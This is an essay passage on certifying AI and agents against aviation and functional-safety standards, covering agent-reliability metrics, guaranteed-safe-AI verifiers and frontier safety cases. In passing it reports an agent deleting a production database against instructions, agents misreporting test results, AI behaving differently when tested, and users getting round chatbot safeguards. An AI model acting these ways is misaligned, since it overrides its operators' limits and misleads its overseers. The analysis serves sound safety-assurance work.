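The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use. Halldale reports that it wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft equipment, with inputs, processing and decisions that people can follow. It also wants human operators to keep sole authority over decisions. Its best argument is that developers should understand their products, even those labelled "AI". A network may also give a confident answer outside its operational design domain without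 warning the crew.

Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace takes nearly the opposite view. In a discussion reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Ford says engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. Ford thinks pilots do not care whether a function runs on a neural network or conventional code, as long as it works and alerts them if it fails. Ford adds that a trained network is frozen, so the same input always gives the same output.

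Ford's approach works at DAL D, where 3,000 hours of testing without a failure can support the target. It is harder to defend at DAL A, where no test is long enough, so developers of conventional software must also show how the code meets its requirements. Judging a network only by its behaviour would therefore hold it to a lower standard than ordinary code. Freezing the network's weights makes its mistakes repeatable but does not make them rare.

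The pilots' position is also incomplete. An explanation can help a crew notice a wrong output, but it does not lower the rate of wrong outputs, and keeping a human in charge helps only if that person can catch the errors in time. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. If pilots catch nine in ten wrong outputs, the rate of uncorrected errors falls tenfold, but somebody has to show that they catch that many when they are tired, busy and used to the system being right.

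## General-purpose models and agents

The standards for aircraft and cars assume that developers know what a neural network is for and where it will operate. A large language model has no fixed function or environment. Its developer trains it to continue text, and customers use it to write software, summarise medical notes or answer passengers' questions. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a database. It uses the result of each action to choose the next.

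Failures are also harder to define. The compressor's network either recognises a surge or misses it, but a language model can fail by producing fluent text that misleads its reader. Pan and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained an invented court quotation. Agents can also take unauthorised actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

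Under Pan and colleagues' definition, an unauthorised action would count as a failure, and so would a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning. An agent that stops and hands over to a person when its evidence is incomplete would count as a success. The definition suits safety work, but it makes failures harder to count because somebody has to judge the whole record of a task, not just its result.

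### Measuring how agents fail

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control, and derived twelve measures for agents. Each runs from 0 to 1, and they fall into four groups:

| Dimension | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions |
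| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

For example, outcome consistency is

average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure deliberately leaves out accuracy. An agent that always failed, and always reported no confidence of success, would score perfectly on both outcome consistency and predictability. These scores are useful for comparing agents, but they are not failure rates.

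The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which they handled refunds and booking changes for a simulated airline. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, then tested the agents with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tool faults injected with a probability of 20 percent.

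Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the request was rephrased. Recent models estimated their own success more realistically, but on GAIA their estimates were no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and incorrect charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

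Repeated attempts differed even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. They attribute such differences to causes like rounding and the load on shared servers. It is therefore unsafe to rely on Ford's argument that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input when customers reach the model over the internet.

The safety score has a weakness that matters for any comparison with the standards:

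safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

An agent scores 0.99 if it commits a violation of the highest severity, weighted 1, in one task out of 100, or a minor violation, weighted 0.25, in four tasks out of 100. Aviation standards would set a separate limit for each severity. Rabanser and colleagues partly allow for this by reporting violations at each severity level and keeping safety out of the overall average. They also acknowledge that a language model judged the violations and that they tested only one agent design on each benchmark.

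### Agents and the weakest integrity level

SIL 1, the weakest level in IEC 61508, allows a protective function to fail on up to one demand in ten. Rabanser and colleagues use an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks as an example of one that may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. It appears to sit exactly at the edge of SIL 1, but its position depends on what counts as a demand. Suppose that this agent completes or fails ten tasks an hour, makes 50 tool calls per task, and does serious harm in one failure out of 50:

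| What the engineer counts | Rate | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| All failures per task | 10⁻¹ | Edge of SIL 1 |
| Harmful failures per task | 2 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Harmful failures per tool call | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
| Harmful failures per hour | 2 × 10⁻² | 2,000 times over the SIL 1 limit |

The last row is the right comparison because an agent that works all day and can itself cause the harm should be measured by its dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 allows at most 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a person reviewed every action before it took effect, they would have to catch at least 1,999 of every 2,000 harmful actions to meet that limit.

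The benchmarks are also too small to support strong reliability claims. If an agent never failed any of the 26 airline tasks, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate would still be about 11 percent per task, just outside SIL 1. Repeating each task five times does not help much, since attempts at the same task are not independent. A perfect score on GAIA would lower the limit to 1.8 percent, but only for tasks like GAIA's. Bloomfield and Rushby say that typical benchmarking of AI systems is not statistically valid testing and cannot provide this kind of assurance.

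Accident reports cannot fill the gap yet because they rarely include a measure of exposure. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure for agents by hours of work or number of tool calls, as mileage does for cars.

### Who can carry out the eight steps

Suppose the compressor's owner buys access to a general-purpose model and builds an agent to plan maintenance. The agent reads test records, writes work orders and can put either of the two shutdown channels into test mode, which disables it. The traditional eight steps then divide between two companies:

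| Step | What the model's developer can do | What the plant's developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Guess at likely uses | Describe the vessel, the channels, the records and the technicians |
| 2. System requirements | Set general aims, such as following instructions | Require a yearly test of each channel |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Consider widely shared hazards, such as help with weapons | Notice that the agent could disable both channels at once |
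| 4. Safety requirements | Write general rules of conduct | Require one working channel at all times |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check the rules against the hazards it thought of | Check whether a wrong channel number in a record could defeat the rule |
| 6. System specification | Describe the training and the network's structure | Specify the permissions and approvals around the model |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Test the model broadly | Test it on the plant's tasks and verify the permission software |
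| 8. Assurance case | Supply evidence about the model | Argue that the whole system is safe |

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers have to carry out the first five steps. The sixth and seventh steps are difficult for both companies. Khlaaf similarly argues that a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk, and proposes defining an operational design domain for each use, as developers do for self-driving cars.

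Rules built into the model cannot replace this work. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a user who asks a model to rewrite some text. The user may be improving their English or disguising plagiarism, and the request may not reveal which. They add that a general-purpose model faces more demands than any one application, so perhaps it should have stronger assurance, even though this is harder to provide. They suggest that its developers study representative applications in detail. Developers could also borrow the nuclear industry's "design basis events", the worst credible events that a plant must survive, such as the largest tsunami, though it may be hard to list enough of them for AI.

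The plant's developer can get a fairly strong guarantee for one requirement, that the agent must not disable the second channel, because a short conventional program can refuse any command that would do so. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. However, the program would not stop the agent from reporting that a channel had passed a test it had failed, and a technician might believe the report.

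A second agent could check the first one's reports, but Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model had a strong tendency to fail together. In some hierarchies of agents, unauthorised actions also became more frequent as tasks passed down through more levels, even when the agents completed more tasks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious way to use an AI system that nobody understands. The approach needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

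Engineers already have much of what they need for the maintenance agent. The world model could be the fault tree for the two channels, with their failure rates and test intervals. The specification could limit unchecked overpressure to once in 400 years. The verifier would calculate the risk under each schedule the agent proposed and reject the schedule if the risk was above that limit. The guarantee would not depend on how the agent chose the schedule.

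The proposal more broadly aims to cover AI systems that act in much less orderly settings, including household robots and systems that give medical advice. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would give. The grades for world models range from having no model, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers have eleven levels, starting with no quantitative guarantee, and only the top three give strong guarantees.

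They argue that testing alone cannot be enough, because an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test, and because powerful AI will change the conditions it works in. They also think people may find it easier to understand the world than the AI. For instance, the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. Any argument for safety relies on assumptions about the world, so it is better to write those assumptions down where regulators can challenge them.

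The strength of the guarantee still depends on the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will meet its specification with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A system that makes one decision a second takes 36,000 steps in a ten-hour flight. Keeping the chance of a violation to 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 10⁻⁸ for the flight, would require an ε of no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

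Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest specifying a range of things a person might do and proving the plan safe for all of them. This is sound, but if the range includes a technician ignoring every instruction, the verifier may reject every useful plan.

They reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. I find this reply weak because such a system might predict the world well without giving people a model they could check. It would also need to be accurate only about its own plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

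Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. They accept that the others may be implicit, but think that hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case each need explicit attention because they consider these the most important and failure-prone parts of the process. On the 737 MAX, for example, a perfect verifier could have approved MCAS if Boeing's engineers had built a world model in which pilots always respond to a false activation within seconds.

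Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every effect relevant to safety, and they want the public to help decide what risk is acceptable. They also propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a backup if events contradict the model. These measures would help, but requiring the model to include every relevant effect does not give engineers a way to discover which ones they have left out. Monitoring might reveal a wrong assumption only after it had begun to cause harm.

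### What the research programme has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains, and so build agreement that powerful AI should work only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

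Both parts of the plan have changed. In late 2025 the agency cancelled the strand that was to develop specialised AI models and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then programme director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann wrote in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

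The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. In mid-2026, the team was still working with companies to build and test systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the tools was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations.

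That choice has good precedent. Verified software from HACMS, an earlier American programme, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But a verified firewall is conventional software, even if AI writes both the code and the proof. The later programme has therefore moved, at least for now, from guaranteeing an AI system's behaviour to guaranteeing the software it writes, which is considerably easier.

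The revised plan is also closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's position. Ammann acknowledges that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases, which is part of hazard analysis and requirements validation.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, have begun to use safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. The British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, and other industries followed. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a traditional safety case argues that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific place, while a frontier case usually considers a model apart from any use and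 addresses whether it has dangerous capabilities and whether people can control it. Typical concerns are that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, hide its behaviour, or undermine oversight.

The AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023 grade how dangerous a model's capabilities are and therefore how many precautions it needs. Dalrymple and colleagues liken them to safety integrity levels (SILs), but a SIL limits how often a function may fail, and an AI Safety Level sets no failure rate.

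Some safety cases for frontier models claim that a model cannot do something, which can be a very strong argument. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two ways of arguing that a civil nuclear reactor will not explode like a bomb. Showing that the core contains too little fissile material is much more convincing than calculating that an explosion is unlikely. But the claim about the reactor follows from physics, while a claim about a language model relies on tests, and somebody else may find a way to draw out an ability that the testers missed. Developers also can't use this argument once models acquire the ability.

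The developer then has to argue that safeguards will prevent misuse, and a failure rate would be most useful here. Habli and colleagues list the main evidence as capability evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. None of these gives a failure rate by itself. If testers find 12 ways around a safeguard in a month, nobody can turn that into a probability without knowing how many people will try to misuse the model and how skilled they are. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that methods for evaluating AI lack the theories needed to support quantified confidence. A developer could state a failure rate in a frontier safety case, but would struggle to justify it as the traditional standards require.

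For ordinary use, a developer could sample real requests and measure how often the model gives a harmful answer, perhaps with the methods for estimating rare outputs. Misuse is different because the attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a safeguard randomly fails on one harmful request in a million. An attacker who uses a program to send a million variations has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, and a skilled attacker would not choose the variations at random. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

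Habli and colleagues propose joining the two kinds of safety case, so that the argument about the model supports a second argument about the system that uses it, including its hazards, backups and human overseers. This would give the model developer's evidence a definite purpose, but it would not supply missing numbers. The compressor's owner might accept the developer's case that the model will not help anyone make a nerve agent, but would still have to find out how often the AI agent reports that a broken shutdown channel is working.
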